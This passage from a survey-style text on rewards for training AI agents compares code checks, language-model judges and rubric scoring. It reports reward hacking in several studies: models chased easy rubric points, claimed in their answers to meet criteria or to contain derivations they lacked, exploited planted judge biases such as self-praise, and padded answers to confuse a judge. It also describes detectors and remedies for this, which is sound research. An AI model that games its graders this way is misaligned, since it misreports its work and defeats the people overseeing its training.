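The combined reward did best in every row. Of the other two, code did better in three rows and the judge did better in three. Training the largest model with either one alone left it worse on τ²-bench than before training.

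Two of the paper's examples suggest why the combination helps. In one, the agent tried to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. Code that expected a change would have marked the attempt as failed, but the record showed that the task was complete. In the other, a tool error misled the agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it. Those calls succeeded, so a judge that read only the record could have passed the attempt. The database showed that the event the user meant had not changed.

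The size of the gain may depend on how buggy the environments are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 100 of them and reported bugs in 83. Verification code that assumes a working application will misjudge some attempts in a buggy one. The code-only reward also gave no partial credit, so the rewards being compared differ in more than what produces the verdict.

The judge cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or less than 0.2 cents per attempt in a full batch. Su and colleagues had estimated that a call to GPT-4 would cost 1 to 10 cents, which they considered too expensive to do for every episode. Cost is therefore a weak objection to judging each episode once, but still a strong objection to judging every step within an episode.

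Consistency is a bigger concern. Wang, Xu and colleagues had three other models judge 100 attempts five times each, with the code's evidence available. The five verdicts were not unanimous on 9.2 percent of attempts for GPT-5.1, 18.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 23.7 percent for Qwen3.5. These figures measure only consistency, not whether the verdicts were right.

### How agents exploit worded rewards

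A rubric can be written in words while the rule that combines its verdicts is in code. That rule is usually a weighted sum, which can fail in the same way as the grid with four doors, where opening every door earned more than delivering the package. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this failure in medical advice. A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on rubrics in which each criterion added a fixed amount to the reward. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics of that kind, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

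When the reward is the sum of the scores on each criterion, the model's best strategy is to target the criteria that are easiest to meet. A reminder to drink water can add as much reward as the right decision about emergency care, and it requires no clinical reasoning. The researchers saw this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

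One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if all of them are met. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model independently meets two easy ones 90 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time. If each criterion met adds 1/3 to the reward, raising any of the three probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the expected reward. If the reward is 1 when all three are met and 0 otherwise, the same improvement adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 for an easy criterion and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for the hard one.

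Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Halving the permitted length of answers instead raised it only to 27.1, so long answers were not the main cause of the low score. Having the judge give one score for the whole checklist worked at least as well as grouping, at 36.7. These results are evidence against adding up separate verdicts, but only weak evidence for requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a group. All these scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping can also be too strict. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the GRPO groups received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

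Agents can also earn reward by describing good work instead of doing it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers from a stronger model that could see the rubric, then used reinforcement learning to train it on rubric scores for science questions. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of its answers for mentioning the rubric or asserting their own quality. In one answer, the model was supposed to derive a probability distribution but instead wrote that the derivation was there and met the criteria, and the judge gave it full marks.

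When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims and regraded the flagged answers, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For their final comparison, they required another judge to quote the passage that satisfies each content criterion, then checked that the quotation appeared in the answer.

It is usually hard to tell when such exploitation begins, because nobody knows the true quality of an open-ended answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias. One judge scored answers normally, and a second added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen trait: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on two sets of tasks.

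The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the trait already appeared more often in good answers, probably because training reinforced the trait along with quality. The bonus for self-praise did the most damage on health questions. The model trained with that bonus scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

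The researchers also built a detector that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from a training run but isn't given the bias. It compares early answers with late ones, picks out a trait that may be spreading, counts how often that trait appears, and narrows down when the spread began. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of when the spread began were off by an average of 20 steps. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms.

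### Code for facts, words for meaning

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for dividing the work between code and a model. This benchmark is set in a simulated phone with email, calendar and other apps, and its verifier compares the changes the agent made with reference actions. Code checks facts such as which email the agent answered, whether the actions came in a permitted order, and whether they were on time. A language model judges only flexible text, such as the content of a message.

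This mixed verifier matched human labels on 98 percent of 450 runs, compared with 72 percent for a judge alone. Of the runs that the judge alone accepted, 47 percent were wrong, compared with 1 percent of those that the mixed verifier accepted. The code can still be too strict. It fails an agent that sends the right message through a different app from the reference, so the instruction has to specify the app.

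When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the mixed verifier as a training reward, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. The only action to check in those tasks is the final answer, so the reward depended almost entirely on the judge. The agent filled its answers with increasingly complex material that confused the judge into passing them. A general check on answer style stopped this. The answers to these tasks are supposed to be short and easy to verify, so code could probably have checked more of them directly.

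For the refund request in τ-bench, code can check the database and the ticket lookup, while a judge decides whether the reply explains the refusal. An explicit rule for combining the three results is

R = unchanged × looked_up × explained,

where each factor is 1 or 0. Silence earns nothing, and a polite reply can't make up for an unauthorized refund. That second safeguard matters because a judge that reads only the conversation can miss a forbidden change, as Im found.

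The case for a fixed rule over a judge with the final say is partly indirect. VeriCUA uses fixed rules and Agent World Model leaves the final decision to a judge, but no experiment here compares the two in training. Still, a programmer can test a fixed rule on every combination of results, and an agent can't use persuasive text to override a failed check. If the code's evidence is unreliable, for example after a server error, the rule can mark the attempt as undecided and leave it out of training.

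The running example needs no judge because the key, the door, the package, the agent's position and the step count are all facts about the state. A judge would be useful if the task also required the agent to leave a note explaining where it found the package.
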